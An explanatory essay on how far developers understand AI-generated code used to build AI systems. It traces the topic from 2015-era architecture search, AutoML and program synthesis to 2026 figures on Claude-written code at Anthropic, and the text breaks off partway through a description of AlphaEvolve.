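# AI systems that write software for other AI systems: the evidence from around 2015, and whether developers still understand the code

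## What a program is made of, and what it means to understand one

AI systems are software, and developers build them with other programs, which prepare data, train a model on it and measure the result. For a long time people wrote all of these programs by hand, but from about 2015 automatic methods began to take over parts of the work, first by choosing the design of neural networks and later by writing ordinary program text. Generated code is program text that an AI system or another automatic method wrote. When developers build an AI system with generated code, whether anyone knows what they have deployed depends on which part of the system one asks about and what counts as knowing.

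### The layers of an AI system

A very small language model has all the parts of a large one. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted everything such a model needs into one Python file of about 200 lines. The model learns letter by letter from about 32,000 names, then produces new ones such as "kamon" and "karai".

Most of the file is training code, the ordinary software that prepares data, trains a model and measures it. This code shuffles the names, replaces each letter with a whole number, and repeats one step a thousand times. In each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next letter. The code computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the letter that came next, averaged over the name. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each adjustable number in the model would raise or lower the loss, and shifts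 the number accordingly. In Karpathy's guide to *microgpt*, the loss starts near 3.3, which is what giving all 27 symbols equal probability would produce (−ln(1/27) ≈ 3.3), and falls to about 2.37.

A neural network's architecture is the set of operations it applies and their order. In Karpathy's *microgpt*, a single function of a few dozen lines defines it. Architecture search automatically proposes architectures, trains them and keeps those that score best, so no person has to design that function. Hyperparameters are settings that someone chooses before training. In *microgpt*, they include one layer, a width of 16 numbers and a learning rate of 0.01, which scales each change that training makes to the network's parameters.

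That leaves the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the model behaves. Nobody writes them by hand; they start out random, and training sets them. *microgpt* has 4,192 weights. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had 1.6 billion, and Karpathy says modern language models have hundreds of billions.

Training code, architecture and hyperparameters are text that a programmer with some mathematics can read. Anyone can print out the weights too, but the printout is a list of decimals with no comments to explain them. The Transformer Circuits Thread, the research page of Anthropic's interpretability researchers, describes one obstacle to interpreting them, which is that a single neuron, one of the small units whose output the weights determine, often seems to mix many unrelated concepts. People could not read the weights even when they typed every line of the training code, so generated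 code did not create that problem. It does put at risk their understanding of the training code, architecture and hyperparameters, which they could read.

Code written by an AI need not be harder to read than code written by hand. A user called Entrpi reported in a comment under Karpathy's file that Karpathy had written it by hand after failing to get a language model to condense the method into one clear file. Entrpi then had an AI agent write two versions from high-level guidance, without editing the code, and found them clearly documented.

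### One small function

The vocabulary of checking is easiest to learn on a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year. A specification is an exact statement of what a program must do, and the rule in the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* will serve as one: years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a year ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. In Python, where `%` gives the remainder after a division, a programmer might write:

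```
y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

Suppose a programmer checks for leap years with only `y % 4 == 0`. Developers use a test suite, a set of inputs with expected results, to accept or reject a program. If the suite contains the years 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2025, this program gets all four right. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015), a study of programs that repair other programs, would call it plausible because it passes the available tests. A correct program does what its makers intended on all inputs, and this one fails on 1900 and 2100. If 1900 were added to the suite, this program would fail, but `y % 4 == 0 and y != 1900` would pass and still get 2100 wrong.

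Whether a program is correct also depends on what its specification requires. According to *Question 20.32* of the comp.lang.c FAQ, a list of standard answers for C programmers, the short leap-year test, which checks only divisibility by four, is accurate from 1901 to 2099. The only century year in that span is 2000, which was a leap year. The short test is therefore correct in payroll software for living employees but a bug in a program for historians.

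In code review, a reviewer reads and approves a proposed change before it goes into the team's shared code. A reviewer who knows the calendar would notice at once that the century rule was missing, even without a test, while one who doesn't would probably approve the change. Storey (2026) points out in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that review also spreads understanding of the code through the team.

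Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program meets its specification. For a leap-year function, running it on every year in the range and comparing each answer with the rule gives the same guarantee. But a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, too many for any computer to test, so a proof has to cover them all at once by reasoning. Both methods show only that the program meets its specification. If the specification's writer forgot the century rule, the proof would certify a program that ignores the rule.

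### Three senses of "opaque"

People call code opaque when they cannot read it, when they have not read it, or when they can read it but do not know the reasons for it. These conditions have different causes, and each can occur without the others.

For unreadable code, take the leap-year check that Hüffner (2025), in *A leap year check in three instructions*, obtained while looking for a faster one. He guessed at the form: multiply the year by a constant, keep only certain binary digits of the product, and compare what remains with a threshold. That left 96 binary digits of constants to find, far too many to try one by one. He therefore used z3, a solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. About half an hour of computing produced this:

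```
((y * 1073750999) & 3221352463) <= 126976
```

The line is right for every year from 0 to 102499, though nothing in it is recognizably about a calendar. Hüffner had constants that worked before he could explain them, and much of his article explains why they work. The result depends on three groups of digits in the product, which a single comparison checks in the right order. The top two digits are both zero when the year is divisible by 4. Five in the middle are all ones when it is divisible by 100. They are also all ones in some other years, such as those ending in 14 or 57, but the top digits have already excluded these. The last four are all zero when the year is divisible by 16, which for a multiple of 100 is equivalent to being divisible by 400.

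So whether something is "unreadable" depends partly on how much work it takes to decode. An expert needed an article to decode three constants. The 4,192 weights of *microgpt* came about in a similar way. A person supplied the form, and an automatic procedure filled in the numbers.

Unread code may be perfectly clear. The first version of the leap-year function is opaque to a company if a language model wrote it, the tests passed and nobody opened the file. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, cite a study of 621 student diaries in which the researcher, Ahmad, identified a habit of "black-box code acceptance", which is this condition under another name. Something close to it happens in research too. Several publications had discussed the automatic repairs that Qi and colleagues examined, yet they could find no earlier systematic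 check of whether the repairs were correct. (Some people had certainly looked at them, so "unread" is a little too strong.)

Code does not always show why it was written the way it was. Microsoft Excel, for example, treats 1900 as a leap year. A programmer who saw this in the code would think it was a mistake and might well delete it, but Microsoft explains in *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* that it is deliberate. An older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, made the assumption to simplify its handling of leap years, and Excel's makers copied it so that users could move worksheets between the two programs. Correcting it now would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day, while leaving it produces wrong weekdays only for dates before March 1, 1900, which few people use. The code is wrong by the Naval Observatory's rule but correct if the specification is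 "use the same dates as Lotus", and nobody could work out from the code alone which of the two its programmers had in mind. Microsoft recorded the reason, but when nobody has done so and the people who knew it have left, careful reading of the code will not recover it.

### Naur's account of understanding

The best-known account of what programmers know is *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. Naur argued that the proper aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program deals with its problem, and that the program text is secondary. He took "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person who has a theory can do something well and can also explain it, defend it and answer questions about it.

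Naur named three abilities of programmers who have the theory of a program. They can explain how each part of the program's text corresponds to something in the world, justify why each part is as it is, and respond to a demand for change with a modification that fits the existing design. For the leap-year function, explaining means knowing that the seasons repeat about every 365.2422 days, that a leap year every four years would give an average year of 365.25 days, and that the century rule brings this down to 365.2425. Justifying might mean saying why the programmer kept the slower, readable version. A customer's request for dates that match Excel's would test the third ability.

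Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B had to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B received the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in the documentation. Group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made that structure useless.

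Naur considered a program alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can give an intelligent answer. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone, but he softened this almost at once, advising that the attempt is costly and may yield a different theory. He thought a new team would usually do better to discard the program text and start again.

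The evidence for all this is thin. Naur offered two cases, the compiler and a monitoring system of some 200,000 lines, which he knew from his own experience or from people directly involved. He complained that nobody had tested programming methods in proper controlled experiments, but he offered no experiment for his own view either. He argued that a theory can live only in human beings because placing a change well requires seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and such resemblances, like those between faces or tunes, cannot be put into rules. That argument looks weaker now than it did in 1985, because computers recognise faces without anyone having written rules for it. It is not needed for the narrower claim that full documentation failed to convey the compiler's design to a capable and motivated group, and that the people who had built the compiler could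 supply what was missing.

Generated code can work from its first day even though no person has ever held its theory, a case Naur did not consider.

### Cognitive debt

In 2026, software researchers are calling that condition cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the accumulated gap between what a person or team understands about a system and what they need to understand for their present or future work on it. The metaphor comes from "technical debt", Ward Cunningham's 1992 term for the extra work later caused by shipping immature code to save time.

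The second half of the definition matters as much as the first, because it makes the debt depend on the work someone has to do. Someone who only calls Hüffner's function needs to know the range of years for which it holds, and can ignore the rest without incurring any debt. Someone who has to adapt it to 64-bit numbers needs the whole explanation. Tavantzis and colleagues grant that developers have always used libraries and copied fragments that they did not fully understand, but argue that generative AI has changed the scale and speed at which this happens. The 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources they reviewed include accounts of the gap growing unnoticed while the code worked and passed its tests. Those accounts show that practitioners recognise the problem, but the review did not try to estimate how common it is.

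Writers use the term "cognitive debt" in different ways. Oertel and colleagues trace one use to a study of essay writing, where it described weaker mental engagement among people who wrote with ChatGPT. Their own experiment concerns individual cognitive debt, meaning one person's insufficient understanding of a system for a particular task. Storey applies the term to a team's shared understanding. If a developer cannot follow part of a program but an available colleague can, the developer has cognitive debt by the individual definition, but the team may have none.

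## What machine learning designed and wrote for machine learning around 2015

Between 2015 and 2017, several research groups used machine learning to do work that programmers and machine-learning engineers had done by hand. Some systems chose settings, some designed neural networks, and some produced program text or a substitute for it. Their output varied a good deal in how much of it a person could read and in whether anyone knew the reasons for it.

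### Settings

To build a model that predicts from measurements which tissue samples are cancerous, someone has to choose a learning method, decide how to prepare the data, and set the hyperparameters of both. *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning* (Feurer, Klein and colleagues, 2015) introduced auto-sklearn, a program that makes these choices. It draws on scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and picks from 15 classifiers (methods for sorting examples into classes), 14 ways of transforming the input features and four ways of preparing the data, such as filling in missing values. Together these components have 110 hyperparameters, most of which matter only if the program picks the component they belong to.

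There are too many combinations to try them all, so auto-sklearn uses Bayesian optimization. It trains a model with one combination of settings and measures the error on data held out from training. It then fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the error of untried combinations, and uses those predictions to choose the next one, balancing promising regions against unexplored ones.

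Feurer and colleagues added two things to this known method. First, they ran a 24-hour search on each of 140 public datasets and stored the best result. Given a new dataset, auto-sklearn computes 38 figures that describe it, such as the number of examples and of classes, and starts with the settings that worked for the 25 datasets with the most similar figures. Second, auto-sklearn uses models that an ordinary search would throw away to build an ensemble, a group of models that vote. It repeatedly adds whichever of the 50 best models most improves the group's predictions.

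Even without these additions, auto-sklearn did significantly better than its predecessor Auto-WEKA on 6 of 21 datasets, tied on 12 and lost on 3. The full system won the automatic track in the first phase of ChaLearn's AutoML challenge, a public competition. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its error was 1.55%, slightly worse than the 1.50% of one of its own classifiers tuned separately, but no single classifier was best on all datasets. Auto-sklearn handled only classification, and mostly small and medium-sized datasets. Feurer and colleagues left deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, for later.

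Ecosyste.ms' *auto-sklearn*, a catalogue page that reproduces the tool's documentation, gives an example in which the user's whole program is four lines of Python that load the tool, create a classifier, fit it to the data and make predictions. The user gets a fitted predictor but no new code. People wrote every method inside it, and the code is open source, so a user could find out what the program had chosen. The risk to understanding is mostly that users never look. If they do, they may find that the predictor combines the votes of dozens of models, each included because adding it reduced the error.

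### Designs: the search of 2015

An architecture search has more freedom than a settings search because it can combine operations in ways nobody has tried. In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) used one to look for better recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. The standard design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It has several gates, which are lists of numbers that multiply other numbers to control how much of them gets through. The GRU (gated recurrent unit), from 2014, was an alternative with fewer parts.

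People had designed both, but had reasons for only part of each design. A basic recurrent network recomputes its whole memory at every step, and the signal used to adjust its weights during training can shrink to almost nothing as it passes back through many steps. The LSTM instead adds a change to its existing memory, which preserves the signal. Jozefowicz and colleagues accepted that explanation but found many of the LSTM's other parts hard to justify, and wanted to know whether a search could find a better design.

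The search kept a list of the 100 best architectures so far, which at the start held only the LSTM and the GRU. At each step it either tested an architecture from the list with another 20 random hyperparameter settings on each of three tasks, or mutated one into a new candidate. In the first task, the network had to do arithmetic on numbers cluttered with stray letters, as in `3e36d9-h1h39f94eeh43keg3c=`, where the digits give 3369 − 13994433. In the second, it had to predict the next character in a file of nested XML tags, and in the third, the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words of English. For each task, the program divided the architecture's best accuracy by the GRU's, and the lowest of the three ratios was the architecture's score.

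The program represented each architecture as a diagram whose nodes are operations. To mutate it, the program picked a probability at random and changed each node with that probability. It could swap one activation function (a fixed curve that maps one number to another) for another, turn an addition into a multiplication or a subtraction, insert or delete a node, or add the result of an earlier node as an input. Most mutations were small, but some were large.

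Because training takes a lot of computation, the program first gave each candidate a quick test. The candidate had to read five letters and repeat them in order, which an LSTM could learn to do in under four minutes, and the program discarded any with an accuracy below 95%. It tried the rest on the first real task with 20 random hyperparameter settings, and a candidate moved on to the next task only if it reached 90% of the GRU's best result. Jozefowicz and colleagues evaluated 10,000 architectures, of which 1,000 passed the initial test. Those 1,000 had an average of 220 hyperparameter settings each. Adding the one setting used to test each of the 10,000 candidates gives a total of 230,000 configurations.

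The design that did best on arithmetic was MUT1. Here x is the current input, h is the memory before the step and h_next the memory after it:

```
z      = sigm(Wxz·x + bz)
r      = sigm(Wxr·x + Whr·h + br)
h_next = tanh(Whh·(r ⊙ h) + tanh(x) + bh) ⊙ z  +  h ⊙ (1 − z)
```

Each W is a grid of weights and each b is a list of weights. Training sets their values. The function sigm maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The sign ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number.

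The first line computes a gate, z, from the input alone. It determines how much of each number in the memory the network will overwrite. The second line computes another gate, r, from the input and the memory. This gate determines how much of the old memory goes into the new content. The third line uses the outer tanh to produce that new content from the filtered memory, the squashed input and the list bh. It then blends the new content with the old memory, replacing the old number where z is 1 and keeping it where z is 0.

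A programmer could type this into training code in a few minutes, and could also see where it came from. The GRU has the same two gates and the same blending. It differs in letting the memory influence z as well, and in passing the input through a grid of weights where MUT1 has tanh(x). (The GRU also uses z and 1 − z the other way round, but this makes no practical difference, because training can reverse the signs of the weights.)

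The accuracies below are the best that each architecture reached on the three tasks. Higher is better.

| Architecture | Designer | Arithmetic | XML | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | people | 0.892 | 0.425 | 0.089 |
| GRU | people | 0.896 | 0.460 | 0.091 |
| MUT1 | search | 0.921 | 0.475 | 0.090 |

MUT1 made about a quarter fewer errors than the GRU on arithmetic and roughly matched it on language. Part of its lead over the LSTM came from a poor default in the LSTM. Changing one starting value, the forget-gate setting, closed about a third of the gap on arithmetic.

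People can read MUT1, and it is opaque only in that they don't know the reasons for its design. Jozefowicz and colleagues give its equations and scores but don't explain why z should ignore the memory or why the input needs no weights of its own in the third line. Nobody had a reason for these changes when the program made them, and they survived because the scores were good. In Naur's terms, a programmer could explain what each part of MUT1 does but could not justify it. The blending in the last line is an exception, since the search inherited it from designs whose makers had a reason for it.

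This gap in understanding already existed for human-made designs. Jozefowicz and colleagues call the human-made GRU "similarly difficult to justify", and they investigated the LSTM by removing its parts one at a time. Removing the forget gate, which controls how much old memory the network keeps, reduced the LSTM's arithmetic accuracy from 0.892 to 0.293, while removing the output gate reduced it only to 0.867. Researchers can use the same method to investigate why a machine-made design works, but this takes extra work after the design exists.

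Good scores in the search also did not reliably predict performance under other conditions. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorizes less. The search did not use it because the larger models that benefit from it required too much computation to train thousands of times. When Jozefowicz and colleagues later added dropout, the old LSTM clearly beat all the other architectures, including MUT1, on the Penn Treebank.

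The researchers mainly criticized their own search for not finding anything very new. The three best designs all resembled the GRU. They thought a much longer search would have produced more variety, but evaluating each candidate took too much computation. They concluded that if far better architectures existed, they were not trivial to find.

### Designs: a network that proposes networks

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, replaced random mutation with a neural network that learned which designs to propose. The method relies on describing a network as a string of choices. For a network that classifies images, the string lists the number, height and width of the first layer's filters (small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture), then those of the next layer's filters, and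 so on.

A recurrent network, the controller, produces this string one choice at a time by giving each option a probability. Ordinary code then builds the network that the string describes, trains it and computes a reward, R, from its accuracy on images outside the training set. To improve the controller, Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, which makes choices that led to high rewards more likely. For each design, the change to the controller's weights is proportional to

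```
(R − b) × ∇ log P(design)
```

P(design) is the probability that the controller gave to that string, and ∇ log P(design) is the direction to move the controller's weights to raise that probability. The baseline b is a running average of earlier results. If a design beats the average, R − b is positive and similar strings become more probable, and if it falls short, they become less probable.

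For the first image experiment, Zoph and Le let the controller choose each layer's filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and its number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 options per layer, or about 10<sup>27</sup> possible 15-layer networks. The controller could also add skip connections, which pass one layer's output directly to a later layer. The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors.

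Zoph and Le tested the search on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With those options, it produced a 15-layer network with an error of 5.50%. They then put two pooling layers, which shrink the picture, at fixed positions and had the controller design the rest in blocks of three layers. This brought the error down to 4.47%, and adding 40 filters to every layer of that design brought it to 3.65%. A separate grid search, which tries combinations from a fixed list, tuned the learning rate and other settings.

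The closest human design, a version of a network called DenseNet, had an error of 3.74%. Another version, which used an extra technique to reduce the number of weights, reached 3.46%, but Zoph and Le did not consider that comparison exact because they had not used the technique. In their abstract, they fairly say that their network "rivals" the best human design, but their phrase "from scratch" leaves out how much people contributed to the final figure.

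For language, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the small formula, such as MUT1, that a recurrent network applies at every step. The controller filled in a tree of operations, choosing at each node whether to add or multiply two inputs and which of four activation functions to apply. It tried at most 15,000 of about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible cells. The networks were scored by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 62 is on average as uncertain as one that chooses evenly among 62 words. The best network with the new cell had 54 million weights and reached 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, beating the previous record of 66.0. The controller also found better cells than random search did, so it had learned something about which designs work.

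In 2017, the LSTM, a twenty-year-old design, broke the record. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that many reported gains came from careful choice of settings. They used an automatic tuner to choose the learning rate, dropout rates and a few other settings for a standard LSTM with 24 million weights, fewer than half as many as the machine-designed cell had. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 59.5 with one layer and 58.3 with four. They estimated that a difference of 1.0 was larger than chance would explain, so the LSTM's lead of at least 2.9 over the machine-designed cell was real.

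The machine-designed cell may still have been as good as the LSTM, because Melis and colleagues compared their LSTM result with the cell's published score and did not run their tuner on the cell itself. When they ran the tuner on another recent design, the recurrent highway network, they got a perplexity of 62.2, against a published 65.4. A gain of that size would have put Zoph and Le's cell about level with the LSTM. The published record was therefore weak evidence for a better design, since the choice of settings could matter more than the choice of cell. The winning settings also came from a machine, so automatically tuning a human design had produced a better score than the more ambitious approach of automatically designing a new cell.

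Google's researchers could read the new cell but could not fully explain it. In *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, Le and Zoph (2017) point out that it multiplies two signals at a place where human designs usually do not, perhaps because researchers see "no obvious benefit" in doing so. Other researchers had recently proposed a simpler form of the same idea and argued that it helps preserve the training signal. This offered a possible reason for the multiplication, but that reason played no part in its selection. Le and Zoph planned to analyze the machine's designs more carefully later.

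By then Zoph and Le had already added the cell to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, under the name NASCell, so a developer could put it into a model without knowing why it multiplied values where it did. The same developer probably could not have justified the gates of an LSTM either. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*, Le says of choosing architectures, "We do it by intuition." But a developer can ask a human designer about an intuition, and the answer may help when the design has to change.

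### Program text

Andrej Karpathy trained models to predict the next character of program text eleven years before he used the same approach in *microgpt*, which invents names. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) joined all the source files in the Linux repository into one 474-megabyte file and spent a few days training LSTMs with about 10 million weights on it. Thomas (2025) recalls in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* that the post went viral.

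The output looks like C, the language of Linux. It has indentation, matching brackets, comments, and at the top of some files a copyright notice that the network reproduced character by character. The network made mistakes in anything that depended on the code's purpose or on text much earlier in the file. It used undefined variables and defined variables it never used. It declared functions as returning nothing and then had them return a value. In one place it tested whether `tty == tty`, which is always true. Karpathy did not think the code would compile.

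A C programmer can read every line of this code, but reading it does not lead to understanding because the code has no purpose. Karpathy had not specified what the program should do. He wanted to see how much structure the network could pick up.

He also examined the activity of cells inside the networks and found that about 5% had learned something recognizable, such as whether the current character was inside quotation marks. He could not interpret most of the rest.

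The network in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015), built at Google DeepMind, carried out useful procedures but stored each program as a vector, a list of learned numbers, rather than as text. A single network, shared by all the programs, received the current program's vector and a description of its surroundings, such as the digits its pointers were on. It then produced the name of the next program to run, any arguments for it, and a probability that the current program had finished.

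The network learned from execution traces, step-by-step records of correct runs. For addition, the traces followed the method taught in school. The program ADD calls ADD1 to add one column, ADD1 calls CARRY if there is a digit to carry, and LSHIFT moves every pointer one column to the left. One network learned all 21 programs needed to add, sort and turn a camera toward a model of a car. Reed and de Freitas trained on 32 addition examples of each length up to 20 digits and got perfect addition at every length they tried, up to 3,000 digits.

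The network did not generalize as far when sorting. Reed and de Freitas taught it bubble sort, which sweeps through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order. After 1,216 examples with lists of up to 20 numbers, it could sort longer lists, but it began to fail at around 60 numbers. Its pointers moved the wrong number of steps, and they suspected that the network had trouble counting.

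In ordinary code for bubble sort, a programmer with this problem would look at the line that sets the length of a sweep, but here there was no such line. People could read a trace of what the network had done with a particular list, helped by the names they had given to the subprograms, but the vector for bubble sort was only numbers. People could not read these programs, just as they could not read any other weights. Work of this kind continues, and *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes another neural interpreter that executes learned programs one step at a time.

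Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016), in *DeepCoder*, put the distinction bluntly. They listed a dozen or so recent program-like networks, including Reed and de Freitas's, and observed that none of them could write programs, because none produced source code that a person could read. Their own system did. A user gave it a few examples of inputs with the right outputs, and it searched for a program that fitted them all. For instance, from the input

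```
[-17, -3, 4, 11, 0, -5, -9, 13, 6, 6, -8, 11]
```

a program should produce `[-12, -20, -32, -36, -68]`. This one does:

```
b ← FILTER (<0) a
c ← MAP (*4) b
d ← SORT c
e ← REVERSE d
```

It keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by four, sorts them and reverses the order. Someone who has never programmed could probably follow it.

The neural network in DeepCoder uses the examples to estimate the probability that the program contains each of 34 building blocks from a small special-purpose language. In the example, every output is negative and divisible by 4, which makes FILTER (<0) and MAP (*4) likely. A conventional search then assembles the program by trying combinations, starting with the most likely blocks. There are about two million possible programs of three steps and on the order of 10<sup>10</sup> of five, so the order greatly affects how long the search takes. To find 60%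 of a set of three-step programs, one search method needed a time limit of 27 milliseconds per problem with the network's help and 861 without it. Balog and colleagues also trained a network to write the entire program, symbol by symbol, but it kept up with the other methods only on programs of one or two steps.

A readable, plausible program can still be wrong. The rule "count the even numbers, sort the list, take that many from the front, multiply by four, reverse" also gives the right answer for the example above, but only because the list happens to contain five even numbers and five negative ones. DeepCoder used five examples per problem, which makes such coincidences much rarer but does not rule them out.

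DeepCoder's language had no explicit loops, and Balog and colleagues wrote that DeepCoder could solve problems about as hard as the simplest ones on programming-competition websites. Few outsiders can have depended on it. *Program Synthesis using Conflict-Driven Learning* (2017) compares a rival tool with DeepCoder, but the researchers had to rebuild DeepCoder because the original was not publicly available.

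### The headlines and the experiments

Most people heard about this work through the press, in articles such as MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (January 2017). The article describes the task more carefully than its headline does, as "designing machine-learning software", and reports Google Brain's results on language and images. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had worked on similar ideas in the 1990s, called the results exciting but warned that the method needed far too much computing power to replace experts, even partly.

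The headline fits some parts of an AI system better than others. In Zoph and Le's experiments, the controller chose much of the architecture, and training set the weights. People wrote the training code, the code that turned a string into a network, and the rule for computing the reward. They also listed the options and chose the controller's design. "Make" is therefore an exaggeration, but it has some basis, because software did much of the architecture design, on which experts spent a lot of time.

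In October 2017, The Next Web went further with the headline *Google's AI can create better machine-learning code than the researchers*, and its first paragraph called the system a "self-replicating master". Neither phrase fits the method that Zoph and Le had published. Their controller made choices from a menu instead of writing code, and it did not design another controller. Developers had a diagram of a cell that fitted on a slide, not the pages of machine-written program text that a reader who took "code" literally would have imagined.

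On a more accurate reading, the systems that contributed to machine learning chose settings and designs from spaces that people had defined, and the systems that worked with program text were not building AI systems. The first group includes Auto-sklearn, the 2015 search and Zoph and Le's controller. The second includes Karpathy's network, which imitated Linux source code, and DeepCoder, which wrote list-processing programs. Reed and de Freitas's network did not produce text at all. Automatic bug repair in the same years changed real program text, but in ordinary software. These are only a handful of well-known systems, and a single obscure tool that wrote training code would make this reading false as a claim about the whole period.

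The reading also understates how unpredictable the systems were. People can define a space so large that nobody knows what is in it. Zoph and Le chose addition, multiplication and four familiar functions, and the result still surprised them. Working in a human-defined space also doesn't distinguish systems that produced designs from those that wrote programs, since DeepCoder wrote programs by choosing from a list of 34 items. Karpathy's network was the only one of these systems that could write anything that can be typed, and the only one whose code did nothing.

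A design is also close to program text. Jozefowicz and colleagues represented each architecture as a graph of operations that the programming tools of the day could express directly, and a developer could have mechanically turned MUT1's three equations into three lines of Python. That developer would have typed training code whose content a machine had chosen. They could have read all of it, but their only explanation for why the second term in the third line was tanh(x) would have been that it scored well.

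## What AI systems write for AI development in 2025 and 2026

When MIT Technology Review ran the headline "AI Software Learns to Make AI Software" in 2017, people still wrote the training code, and the software only chose designs from a set of options. By 2026 the headline had become literally true, with AI systems writing a large share of the code used to build other AI systems. Most of this code is ordinary and a programmer can read it, but it may still be opaque in the other two senses, because no one has read it or no one knows the reasons for it.

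Developers first trained much larger networks on enormous amounts of code to predict the next piece of text, as Karpathy's network had done in 2015. By 2023 the resulting language models could write short pieces of working code on request, which programmers copied into their own files. Developers then turned the models into agents, which edit files, run the code, read the error messages and try again. Karpathy's network had no way to discover that its C would not compile, but an agent finds out in seconds. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked the point at which models became able to solve many much harder coding problems.

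### Anthropic's share of generated code

In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most direct figures on how much code AI writes for AI development, in *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a share in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

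The 80% figure is the share of lines merged into production at Anthropic that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because other programs automatically generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have also estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

This share measures who wrote the lines, not who made the decisions. If an engineer described a change in detail, rejected two attempts and accepted the third, all of its lines would still count as Claude's. The figure also covers the whole codebase, including products, and Anthropic does not give a separate figure for training code. Claude does work on the training systems, though. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and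 very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the obscure debugging option responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken a person two to three days.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic thinks even that is somewhat too high, partly because earlier research found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Some of the additional code does work that people would not have attempted. In April 2026, Claude made more than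 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

However, the number of lines matters for whether developers understand the code, even if productivity grew more slowly. Together, the two figures mean that an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would merge about 800 in 2026, about 640 of them written by Claude. People who type a line have read it at least once, so to know the new code as well as the old, the engineer would have to read several times more code than they used to write. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck.

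### A speed test on training code

Anthropic gives every new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. It can rewrite, run and time the code repeatedly, but each version has to pass a fixed set of correctness checks.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the model-training code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

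In a footnote, Anthropic warns against reading too much into the 52-fold speedup. Its size depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and training a real model would not become 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other and with people is more informative, because all of them started from the same code. But the fourfold speedup for people is what they reach in a working day, and someone with a month might do much better.

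The test shows how good models have become at rewriting training code toward a goal someone else has set. No one has to read or understand the winning program, because the score depends only on the timer and the checks. The score also does not reward clear code, and fast code can be very hard to follow, as Hüffner's three-instruction leap-year check was.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind turned the same cycle of rewriting and measuring into a general tool. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves a program by repeatedly proposing changes, scoring them and building on the best.

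A user starts with a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes one program from a database of earlier versions to improve on, and a few others for inspiration.
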